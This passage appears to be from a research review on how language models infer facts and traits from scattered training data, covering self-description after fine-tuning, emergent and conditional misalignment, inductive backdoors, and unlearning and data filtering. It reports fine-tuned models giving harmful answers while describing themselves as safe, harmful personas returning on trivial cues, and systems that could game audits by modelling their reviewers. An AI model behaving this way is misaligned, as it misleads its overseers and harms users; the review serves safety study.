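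Calling the false inferences "hallucinations" is debatable. If everyone in the data who lives in a particular country codes in Java, it is reasonable to predict the same of the next resident. The prediction counts as wrong only because the experimenters know they chose the pairing arbitrarily, which the model cannot learn from its examples. The experiment does show that a model needs very little evidence to adopt such a rule and may then apply it to real people.

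Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on a transformer with a single attention layer. The model's score for an answer depends on a table W, which has an entry for each pair of question word and possible answer. A transformer builds W as the product of its output and value matrices. Theorists often simplify the model by training W directly. Both versions can represent the same tables, but they learn different ones.

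A small example shows why. Let the rows stand for Alice and Raul and the columns for Paris and French. The training data requires high scores for Alice on both and for Raul on Paris, but says nothing about x, Raul's score for French:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Training W directly favours the table with the smallest sum of squares. That sum is 3 + x², so x stays at 0 and the model learns nothing about Raul's language. Training the two matrices separately favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, which is lower when rows share a pattern. The norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the model copies Alice's pattern to Raul. Lin, Chen and Xu's identity bridge relies on the same bias towards shared patterns.

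For the full problem, Huang and colleagues proved that the correct implication beats every alternative by a margin of at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per pair for whom the model saw both facts, and m_test the number for whom it saw only one. With 4 and 16 people, the margin is at least 0.5, compared with at least 1 for the implications in the training data. The margin is positive even if m_train is 1, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the rule is true. The proof assumes a fixed pattern of attention in a one-layer model, so it makes the behaviour of large models less surprising but doesn't establish its cause.

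### How far the results reach

*Connecting the Dots* shows that induction from scattered examples is possible under favourable conditions, and Treutlein and colleagues don't claim much more. They built a data set for each task, in which every document gave evidence about a hidden value. Ordinary training text contains much irrelevant material, which could make induction harder, though its variety could also help. They chose tasks they expected to work and adjusted the difficulty. In their post they say that "basically, all tasks we tried worked". Performance on the more complex tasks was poor and varied with the prompt, so they thought models of the time probably couldn't do this kind of reasoning where it would matter for safety.

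The models in these experiments are now several generations old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both. On three of these it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage came from how it used the information. This suggests that newer models would do better still. But the researchers fine-tuned both models through OpenAI's interface, without access to the weights or the training method, so they couldn't attribute the improvement to size.

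The results for the open models don't show a clear effect of size either. The researchers repeated Parity Learning on Llama 3 with 384,000 training examples, 12 times as many as for the GPT models. Both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions beat the baseline, but the smaller one was better at stating the values, while the larger one was better at using them in some other tasks.

There has been little further work on hidden values. In March 2026, Evans listed only four papers on the inductive form of out-of-context reasoning. Two are the original study and the work on Gemma, both of which used fine-tuning on purpose-built data. None of the four replicates the five tasks on a recent frontier model or shows that a model pooled scattered evidence in this way during pretraining. The other two papers mostly concern behaviour and personas. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats these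 as another case of the same ability, since a model can infer the pattern in its own trained behaviour as it can infer a city from distances.

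## Inferring traits of people and of the model itself

Suppose a researcher trains a model on thousands of choices between gambles in which the riskier option is always the right answer, but no example mentions risk. If the model later describes itself as risk-seeking, it may have inferred this from the pattern in its training data, much as GPT-3.5 inferred that City 50337 was Paris from distances given in separate examples. Alternatively, the new training may have made it answer like the gamblers and daredevils in its earlier training data, who would also say they like risk.

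The inference reading is that the model has inferred a fact about itself. The persona reading is that training has shifted the model towards a familiar character, and it describes itself as that character would. Both can be true, since a model could infer whom its training data describe and then act like that person. The two readings are easiest to tell apart when no familiar character has the trait, or when the model's behaviour doesn't match its self-description.

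### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots (Pangolin, for example, answers in German) but included no examples of their answers. Then they named a chatbot in the prompt, asked a question, and checked whether GPT-3 answered as that chatbot would.

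GPT-3 behaved correctly at most 6% of the time when the training data repeated one sentence about each chatbot 300 times. The untrained model scored 2%, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% when the data instead contained 300 different wordings of each description. Adding examples of three other chatbots at work raised accuracy further, but only when combined with the rewording. The table shows GPT-3's results with both the rewording and the examples, for one wording of the test prompt.

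| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always gives the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% |
| Narwhal | States whether a text is positive or negative | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% |
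| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% |

The average for this prompt was 37%, and two-fifths of it came from Quokka, whose description already contains the sentence the model has to produce. Averages for other prompts ranged from 5% to 42%. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions, so most failures came from not acting on them.

In the two-hop version, the prompt identified the chatbot only by its maker, for example as the assistant made by a company called Latent. One set of documents linked Latent to Pangolin and another linked Pangolin to German, but no document about Latent mentioned German. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. With one prompt, however, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. GPT-3 had never done so in the one-hop results above, which used a different prompt. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain the German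 answers. A count of how often the same models used German for the other companies' assistants would strengthen the argument.

The persona reading explains little here, because no familiar character called Pangolin answers in German. Association is a more serious alternative, since hundreds of sentences mention Pangolin and German together and the name alone might make German words more likely. But association would not explain Raccoon, because a model has to apply the description to find the opposite of a new adjective.

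In a further experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of showing it what to write. A positive film review earned up to 1 point, and any answer in German earned 10 more. The prompt named Pangolin but did not mention German. After 500 steps, a model that had read Pangolin's description answered in German 88% of the time, while a model that had read only about the other chatbots never found the bonus. By the end, though, the first model tended to use German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so it was no longer relying on the fact that had led it to the bonus to decide when to use German.

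Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models could infer which of two news outlets was more reliable when no document said so. The invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of these, the training data also included unattributed descriptions that matched one outlet or the other. When 75% of these matched TechNews, GPT-3 gave TechNews's description for 92% of the other 20 chatbots. When 90% matched, it did so for all 20. This is clearer evidence of inference than the German answers, since GPT-3 had no prior reason to trust either outlet. However, the test only required GPT-3 to repeat a description, not act on it.

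### Recognizing a chatbot from its answers

Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, means working back from behaviour to its likely source. Someone who sees a wet lawn may conclude that it rained, though a sprinkler would also explain it. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots. Pangolin and Albatross came from earlier work, though Albatross now gave only wrong yes-or-no answers. The third, Axolotl, was new and prefers words that begin with a vowel. The training data contained no examples of how any of the chatbots talked.

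The researchers then put sample answers into the conversation as though the model had written them, and asked the model for its name and how it behaves. With no samples, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more answers in German, it did so at least 84% of the time and called itself Axolotl less than 1% of the time. The samples clearly affected its answer, but Pangolin was already its most common answer without them. Given the descriptions, an ideal reasoner would be almost certain that it was Pangolin after a single German answer.

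GPT-4o could not identify Albatross or Axolotl by name, and became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's answers. GPT-4o mini did not reliably identify any of the three chatbots. The models could often describe the behaviour shown in the examples, but were worse at linking that description to the chatbot name they had learned with it in training.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to talk like Axolotl in seven stages, each with a higher proportion of words starting with a vowel. A copy that had learned the descriptions reached one half after four stages, whereas a copy that had not learned them took all seven. Learning the descriptions therefore made the behaviour easier to learn. It is less clear that the model had identified itself as Axolotl. Its use of that name peaked after the second stage and then declined, falling below the starting level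 from the sixth stage, while its behaviour kept moving towards Axolotl's. The researchers suggest that it may have been forgetting the name as training continued.

They propose that the model might reason in steps, from the answers to a description and then to a name, or that the name and the description might have such similar internal representations that one activates the other. Only reasoning in steps should also let the model answer questions such as whether it is named after an amphibian, or which chatbot would not have written the answers. These questions would be a good test, but the two experiments did not include them.

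### How models describe their own training

The gambling example comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), by Betley, Bao and colleagues. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned models to show a tendency, such as making risky decisions, and found that the models could describe it when asked.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments on open models. They trained one model to take gambles, another to write code with security flaws, and a third to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained tendency. The last two columns are for models in which the researchers trained only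 a minimal correction to one layer, or only a single vector added to the model's internal state.

| Trained tendency | All layers | Minimal correction to one layer | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Eliciting "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Eliciting "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

Several of the questions offered only two answers, such as risk or safety, so guessing would often succeed. A better comparison is with the wrong vector. Only 10% to 22% of answers counted as correct when the researchers applied the risk vector to the questions about code, or the reverse. The two vectors were also nearly unrelated in direction, so the model doesn't seem to have a single representation of self-knowledge for every trait.

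Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the success of a single vector, the same kind of change that let Gemma identify a hidden city. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this success to suggest that models know their tendencies partly through introspection, by accessing their own internal states. Bozoukov and colleagues suspect that models may instead adopt a "self-aware persona" for each context. The vector's success alone can't settle this, because a vector that makes risk more attractive in every context will change both the model's choices and its answer to a question about its preferences, whether or not the model uses any information about itself.

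The secret words are harder to explain with a persona, since no familiar character wants people to say "ring". A simpler explanation may be that a model trained to steer conversations towards rings picks "ring" from a list of ten words because the training made it more likely to mention rings in general. A useful control would be to ask the model to choose a word from the list for no particular reason.

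### Preferences that no character has

Randomly generated preferences provide a better test because the model cannot copy them from a character in a book or on a website. It can report them accurately only if training has given it information about those particular preferences.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Plunkett and colleagues ran this test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, such as how much the price of a flat counts against its size. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Each training decision reveals only a little about the weights, so this is also inductive out-of-context reasoning.

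*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated the experiment on models of different sizes. Most could describe their ordinary preferences better than chance without special training, but this may only reflect common sense, which would guide both their choices and their descriptions. Only a model with 32 billion parameters accurately reported random preferences.

That model learned to act on the preferences before it could report them. During training, its score for choosing correctly rose modestly, to 0.92, while its score for describing the preferences accurately rose sharply, to 0.83. The researchers then removed the effects of training layer by layer. Removals affected the version that could report its preferences five to six layers earlier than they affected the version that could not. They infer that the information has to reach the right depth before the model can use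 it in a report. A similar problem may keep models from using Hay's birthplace as a second step.

These results favour inference for at least some traits in some large models. They don't show that models normally describe themselves this way, because drawing on a familiar character may be easier whenever one is available.

### When behaviour and self-description disagree

Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on one kind of harmful answer can make it harmful in unrelated situations, which they call emergent misalignment. On the persona reading, a model trained to write insecure code becomes more like a familiar character, the villain, who would sabotage someone's code and do other harm too.

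Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether such models also describe themselves as harmful. They trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful data, and showed each version one description of a safe AI system and one of a harmful one. Three versions, trained on bad advice about finance, medicine and extreme sports, chose the harmful description as the better match in 96% to 100% of trials. The other three, trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, chose the safe description every time.

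The second group of models, which claimed to be safe, also gave harmful answers. The researchers asked every model 350 questions ten times each and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer. In the second group, the share was 65% for the model trained on insecure code, 92% for the one trained on legal advice and 97% for the one trained on security advice, compared with 87% to 93% for the models that described themselves as harmful. The models that claimed to be safe also failed to recognize their harmful answers. When the model trained on insecure code had to pick its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time if that answer was harmless but 14% of the time if it was very harmful.

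Neither reading predicts this split. A model that had inferred its own tendency should have reported it, and a model that had adopted a villain's persona should have described itself as a villain. The persona reading can account for the split by assuming that some villains lie, but then it would fit almost any self-description. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthens harmful behaviour without strengthening the traits that affect self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the model represents the two in nearly unrelated directions, which supports this.

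The result for insecure code also seems to conflict with Bozoukov and colleagues' 82% to 87%, possibly because the two teams asked different questions. Bozoukov and colleagues asked the model whether it wrote secure code, while Weckauff and colleagues asked what kind of AI system it was. A model may learn that its code is insecure without concluding that it is a harmful system in general. The teams also used different Qwen models, so confirming this would require asking one model both questions.

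Researchers can also produce the mismatch between self-description and behaviour directly. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), they added vectors for risk-taking or broader personality profiles to models' internal states. Across 40 combinations of method, model and task, neither kind of vector changed the models' choices more than a control did, but they changed the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 cases. Vectors based on the models' own choices had a clear effect on behaviour and a weak one on self-description.

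Much of what models write about themselves may not be specific to them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that a model's self-description predicts other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own. The proposed explanation is that models have learned a common picture of AI assistants from text about such assistants. This persona explanation applies to ordinary self-description, and a model could still learn something specific about itself when a researcher trains it heavily on one tendency.

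### Biographical details and old bird names

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), by Betley and colleagues, includes a case that seems to require a model both to infer an identity and to adopt it as a persona. The model was trained on biographical details that were individually harmless but together pointed to Adolf Hitler, and it took on his persona. If no single detail identifies him, the model has to combine several before it can act like him.

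Once the details have made Hitler's persona more likely, that persona may still account for most of the model's behavior, because the model already learned his views in pretraining. To separate identification from imitation, a researcher could present the same details as facts about an unnamed stranger, then ask the model who the stranger was and what its own views are. If the model named Hitler but kept its own views, it would have inferred his identity without adopting his persona.

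Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used this kind of data to test whether an instruction that presents the behaviour as acceptable during training would stop it from spreading. The trained models answered standard questions normally, but the harmful behaviour returned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the new prompt was innocent or had the opposite meaning. They conclude that models can learn "conditional personas". This complicates the persona reading, because a model may have several characters and switch between them on cues that look trivial. A tester who asks a model about itself in an ordinary conversation may therefore get answers from a different character than the one that behaves harmfully.

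In the other experiment from *Weird Generalization*, training a model to use archaic bird names made it behave more generally as if it were in the 19th century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, describe this both as a belief that the model is in the 19th century and as a 19th-century persona. These claims differ because a model that had inferred a date should be able to use it to calculate, for example, the age of someone born in 1820, even when answering in modern English, whereas a model that had only picked up a period style might sound Victorian but get the age wrong.

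The persona reading would be more useful if it predicted how far a trained behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default character which influences all the others. They fine-tuned 120 models under different instructions and compared the model's internal state under each instruction with its state under no instruction. The more alike the two states were, the more widely the trained behaviour tended to spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

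They also intervened by training Qwen3 4B to give its default answers when instructed to be playful, and then training it to flatter users under the same instruction. Without the first step, flattery was 26 percentage points more common under the playful instruction than under others. The first step reduced that difference to 5.6 points. Training the playful model to imitate other characters' answers also reduced the difference, but only to between 11 and 14 points, so some of the effect may come from the extra training itself.

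Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern across five models. They trained each to give unsafe advice on one topic, then compared the share of unsafe answers on that topic, p_in, with the share on another topic, p_out. The two followed

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. For medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, nearly all the variation between models and training settings fitted one line. Training only the last three layers gave a β of 0.37, compared with 0.63 for the first three, so the model could learn the behaviour with less spread. A shared character could explain the regularity, but so could a model inferring that it is supposed to give bad advice. Mukherjee and colleagues define a persona as a consistent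 pattern of behaviour, so their measurements don't show what produces it.

### Sports teams and politics

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. A model could change in this way by inferring a region from the teams and then the region's typical politics, or by shifting towards a stereotypical fan of those teams.

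It did not happen. Terry had registered nine political questions in advance, each answered on a scale from 0 to 9, and the two models gave similar answers to most of them. Neither moved consistently to the left or right. Both gave answers more favorable to gun rights than the original model's, but also more favorable to abortion.

Both fine-tuned models did move away from the original model, sometimes a long way. The original rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while the fine-tuned models occasionally gave a 1. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain that 1, it sometimes defended the answer and sometimes said it had meant 9. He suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general, which the original model usually denies having, or that training may have made them less coherent.

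The null result is weak evidence against both readings. Each model saw fewer than 100 examples, and the two sets of teams may not have pointed to clearly different regions, because several Southern states are also coastal. Asking the models where they were from, which none of the nine questions did, would show whether they failed to infer a region or inferred one and did not connect it with politics. A third model trained on favourite colours would show whether expressing any preference is enough to change the political answers. Someone who tested only the Southern model could easily have mistaken its support for gun rights for evidence of a Southern persona.

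Surprises like this are common. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of training data, and the researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Knowing a trait and predicting a person

Most of these experiments measure only whether a model can name a trait or act it out, not whether it can use the trait to predict or influence someone's choices. A person can know that a friend is cautious, for example, without being able to predict which of two jobs she will take or persuade her to take the other. The secret-word game comes closest to measuring influence, because the model has to get someone else to say the word. But Bozoukov and colleagues scored whether the model could identify the word afterwards, not how often it won.

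Knowing a trait doesn't guarantee good predictions, even when a model is predicting its own behavior. Weckauff and colleagues asked each of their models to predict how harmful a judge would find an answer it was about to give. All of the models overestimated the harm in their harmless answers and underestimated it in their harmful ones, which would also happen if they always guessed somewhere in the middle. The models that correctly described themselves as harmful predicted no better than those that claimed to be safe.

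*Strangers to Themselves* reports a similar gap in models trained on records of their own behaviour. Models trained on how often they behaved in a certain way got better at reporting those rates, but not at using a question's details to predict their answer to it. Models trained to predict single answers got better at that, but not at predicting their general tendencies.

To test whether a model can infer another person's traits, a researcher could scatter an invented person's choices across many training documents, then ask the model to describe her, predict her next choice, and write a message that would change her mind. The researcher could check the description and the prediction against the known rule behind her choices, but testing the message would require real people.

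## What this means for testing whether a model lacks knowledge

Some AI safety researchers want to build capable systems that know little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urged the field to put more effort into such systems, alongside the usual approach of having AI learn what people want. They use "human models" to mean whatever a system learns in order to represent human preferences, behaviour or thinking, such as a network that predicts which outcomes people will approve of.

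Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and engineers review the plan before construction. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about engineers, a plan that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what engineers find convincing, the plan may look good for that reason, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

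They also worry about bugs. They think a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that manipulates them, because it can predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They don't consider these arguments decisive, and they admit that knowledge of people is hard to keep out. A transit plan has to suit passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

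The same reasoning could apply to what a system knows about itself, such as how its developers test it. In either case, a developer who says the system lacks this knowledge needs evidence. A model that can combine pieces of knowledge may pass a test that asks about them one at a time and still know what the developer wanted to keep from it.

### How separate questions mislead

Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that Priya reports to Martin and that the director told Martin the Leeds office will close. A tester looking for sensitive knowledge about the staff asks about each fact, judges both routine, and never asks what the director told Priya's manager. If the model can combine the two facts, a stranger could learn from it that Priya's manager knows about the closure, which would help someone planning to reach him through her.

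Suppose the developer removes the first fact, and the tester confirms that the model can't name Priya's manager. The model may still be able to say what the director told him, if the training data included an email saying that Priya's manager knows about Leeds and the model stored that as a separate fact. In experiments by Ye, Yao and colleagues, a small model that had never seen the exposed one-hop facts still learned to answer two-hop questions that depended on them.

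The model could also infer something about Martin that no document states. Perhaps Priya cancelled an order the morning after the director told Martin about a budget freeze, and moved her deadlines after the director told him about a delay. After enough such incidents, a model might infer that Martin passes news to his team, much as GPT-3.5 inferred a city from its distances to others. It could then predict that Priya already knows about Leeds. A search of the training data for statements that Martin is indiscreet would find nothing. This is the most speculative of the three cases, because researchers have mostly shown such inference with data they built for the purpose.

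### How quickly the questions multiply

A tester could ask the composed questions as well, but there are a great many of them. If each of n entities has b relations, and each relation leads to another entity, the number of chains with k hops is

n × bᵏ

The random graph in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* had 2,000 entities with 20 relations each, or 40,000 one-hop facts. Each fact leads to an entity with 20 relations of its own, so there are 800,000 two-hop chains, 16 million three-hop chains and 320 million four-hop chains. At one question per second, testing the one-hop facts would take about 11 hours, the two-hop chains nine days, and the four-hop chains ten years.

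A random sample gives a good estimate of how often a model can combine facts, but is a poor way to find a few dangerous combinations. If 10 of the 800,000 two-hop answers are dangerous, a sample of 10,000 questions has only about a 12% chance of including any of them. A 95% chance would require about 207,000 questions.

Real knowledge is less regular than this graph, and many chains make no sense. For example, a birth year has no spouse. A tester can also start from the answers that matter and work backwards to the facts that would support them. This takes far less work, but it covers only conclusions the tester has thought of. The count also leaves out inferences that depend on many incidents rather than a chain of stated facts, such as the inference that Martin tends to pass on news.

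### What follows from the facts and what a model works out

A computer can list the logical consequences of a set of facts by applying fixed rules until they produce nothing new. The result is the deductive closure of those facts. In the office example, one rule is enough to add that the director told Priya's manager about Leeds.

The closure contains whatever someone could derive from the facts the model knows, even if the model never derives it. A model that knows both facts may fail to combine them in a single forward pass but succeed when it writes out its reasoning. If it never combines them, a user can still ask it for each fact and draw the conclusion.

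A model can also know things that don't follow logically from the facts it can state. If it stored the email about Priya's manager but can't say who he is, its knowledge of what he was told doesn't follow from anything else it knows. Martin's habit also doesn't follow logically from any number of cancelled orders, however likely they make it.

The right test therefore depends on the danger. If a user might extract a secret from the model, the test should measure what anyone could reconstruct from its answers. If the model itself might act on the secret, the test should measure what the model can derive, with and without written reasoning. Studies of unlearning mostly address the first danger, although they sometimes describe the result as what the model still knows.

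### Removing a fact together with its supports

Unlearning means removing certain knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers may want to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous material. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give the example of removing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter books, are siblings. If the model retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly, the sibling relationship is easy to recover. Deep unlearning aims to remove a fact and prevent anyone from inferring it from what remains.

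This may require removing several other facts. Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the only relevant rule is that people with a parent in common are siblings. The model knows that Arthur is Ron's father and Ginny's father, and that Molly is the mother of both. If the developer removes only the target and one fact about Arthur, the model can still infer the target from the facts about Molly, so the developer must remove at least one of those too. There are four ways to choose one fact about each parent, and some may do more damage than others. If the model also knows that Fred is a brother of both, the developer must prevent it from inferring the target that way as well.

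Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, note that the first work on this problem relied on fixed rules of inference, and argue that real inferences are often less certain. For example, someone who attends board meetings and signs executive decisions is probably a company's chief executive, but this doesn't follow from any strict rule.

They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on 200 facts that each model knew, taken from YAGO3-10, a collection of over a million facts about real entities. For each target, they looked for chains of up to three related facts that might support it. They asked the model whether each related fact was true, and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the remaining facts supported the target. If J is this rating, the effectiveness of unlearning is the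 average of

(J_before − J_after) / J_before

A fall from 5 to 2 gives a score of 0.6. The researchers also calculated the score the usual way, from the model's confidence in the target fact alone. They tested five unlearning methods, in 40 combinations of method, version and model. In most of them, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge could see the supporting facts, and in more than half it was over 30% lower.

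Some of the largest percentage falls mean little because the unlearning had hardly worked in the first place. One score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. The table shows four cases where unlearning had a clear effect. The last column gives the share of questions about nearby, irrelevant facts that the model answered as before.

| Model and method | Score from the target alone | Score with supporting facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
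|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, negative preference optimization | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.474 | 0.289 | 92.9% |
| Llama, SCRUB | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Qwen, SCRUB | 0.963 | 0.941 | 60.7% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the target facts. Negative preference optimization, a related method, lowers their probability relative to the original model. SCRUB trains the model to copy its original behaviour except on the target facts. The first two rows come from versions that trained only a small correction to the weights, and the last two from versions that trained all the weights. The two SCRUB models have the highest scores, but they also changed many answers that should have stayed the same, so Llama's 0.959 reflects general damage more than selective forgetting.

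In one example, a model was no longer confident after unlearning that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it was still fairly confident that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the forgotten fact from these two. This was a good guess rather than a deduction, because an architect who has worked for a property company did not necessarily design every building it owns. A test based on fixed rules would have missed the connection, but a generous judge could also infer many things that the remaining facts barely suggest.

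Wei and colleagues checked the judge against three doctoral students on 50 targets and found that the judge's ratings correlated strongly with the students'. In those cases, the judge also appeared to reason only from the facts it was given. The experiment measures how much a capable outside judge could recover from the unlearned Llama's answers about related facts, but it doesn't test whether Llama could reach the conclusion itself.

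### Cutting the routes to a fact

In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues proposed a way to remove the supporting facts without removing all the knowledge around them. Their method, DUMIC, first searches for chains of facts that connect the two entities in the target fact, then uses a language model to discard chains that don't support the target. It combines the remaining chains into a network and selects a set of facts to remove so that no path connects the two entities. It chooses the set with the lowest total model confidence, so it tends to remove facts that the model holds weakly.

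The search step matters even to testers who never remove anything, because a tester who relies only on a model's answers may overlook routes by which it could reach a conclusion. The researchers prompted the model for facts about each entity, and also used the Jacobian lens to find related entities that it represented internally but did not mention. Adding the lens raised the share of targets for which the search found valid supporting chains from 76% to 93% in Gemma 4 31B and from 91% to 96% in Qwen 3.5 27B.

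The researchers chose 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books for each model, favouring those with the most supporting chains. They scored how far unlearning weakened each chain. A chain's strength is the model's lowest confidence in any of its facts, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give a strength of 0.8. If unlearning reduces the second confidence to 0.2 but doesn't change the first, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. If the model gets either fact wrong, the score is 1. The table gives average scores for negative preference optimization combined with training to preserve other knowledge.

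| Facts removed | Qwen, score | Qwen, nearby answers unchanged | Gemma, score | Gemma, nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 0.387 | 92.6% |
| Targets and every supporting fact found | 0.947 | 61.3% | 0.999 | 19.6% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 0.583 | 84.4% |

For Qwen, the cut had most of the effect of removing every supporting fact but erased much less knowledge. For Gemma, it also erased far less knowledge, but many chains stayed fairly strong. Even removing only the targets weakened the chains, probably because the supporting facts are similar to the targets and unlearning is imprecise. The method also worked less well with more targets. Averaged over the five unlearning methods the researchers tried on Qwen, the score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

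These scores cover only the supporting facts, not the model's answers to composed questions, so a model with a high score could still have the conclusion stored in another form. A model could also guess from their shared surname that Ron and Ginny are related, without knowing who their parents are.

Knowledge that seemed to be gone can also resurface when someone asks about it indirectly or in different words. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for missing this. It also points out that what a developer decides to keep determines what the model can forget. For example, a developer who keeps both facts about Priya and Martin can't make the conclusion that follows from them impossible to derive.

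### When an edit doesn't reach the conclusion

Knowledge editing changes a fact instead of removing it. A good edit should also change everything that depends on the fact, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. They test for them with chains of facts, in data sets such as MQuAKE. Wei and colleagues cite such work as evidence that changing a single fact often doesn't affect a model's wider reasoning.

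Suppose a developer edits the model so that Priya now reports to Dana, whom the director told only about a new supplier. When asked who Priya's manager is, the model answers "Dana". But when asked what the director told Priya's manager, it still answers that the Leeds office will close, an error the direct question did not reveal. The model may have stored that conclusion separately, or it may still have the link from Priya to Martin in a form that the edit did not change.

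If the model instead gives an unrelated answer, the edit may have removed the old route without creating a usable new one. The earlier experiments on layers and exposure give several reasons this could happen. A tester who records only that the model failed to answer "a new supplier" would miss whether it gave an unrelated answer or the old one, which is the worrying result for someone trying to establish that knowledge is absent.

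Wang, Niu and colleagues describe editing and unlearning as working in opposite directions. Editing changes a premise and follows the consequences forward, while unlearning a conclusion requires tracing it back to its premises. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence about unlearning. It may mean the model would not use a changed premise, but it does not show that removing the premise would remove the conclusion.

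### Models that never saw the material

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. A developer can instead remove documents before training, which is closer to what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removing documents about biology that could help someone understand biological threats. They used a public test of related but harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

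They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A more selective version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which removed only 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

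The filtered models did poorly on the biology test but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after training. This is good evidence that filtering had kept most of the knowledge out of the models rather than just suppressing it.

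The filtering result also counts against the extreme view that models readily work out missing facts by combining others. The filter assessed each document separately, so it left in a lot of general biology from which a model might in principle have worked out some of the missing answers. If models readily did this, filtering would have had little effect. But these were fairly small models that answered each question in a single turn, and the test was not designed around facts that can be combined. A stronger model with time to reason might recover more from the same documents.

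The filtered models could use the missing information when it was in the prompt, for example from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other protections, although none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. A developer who calls a model ignorant might mean that it lacks a fact or that it lacks the skills to use that fact, and a filtered model may lack only the fact.

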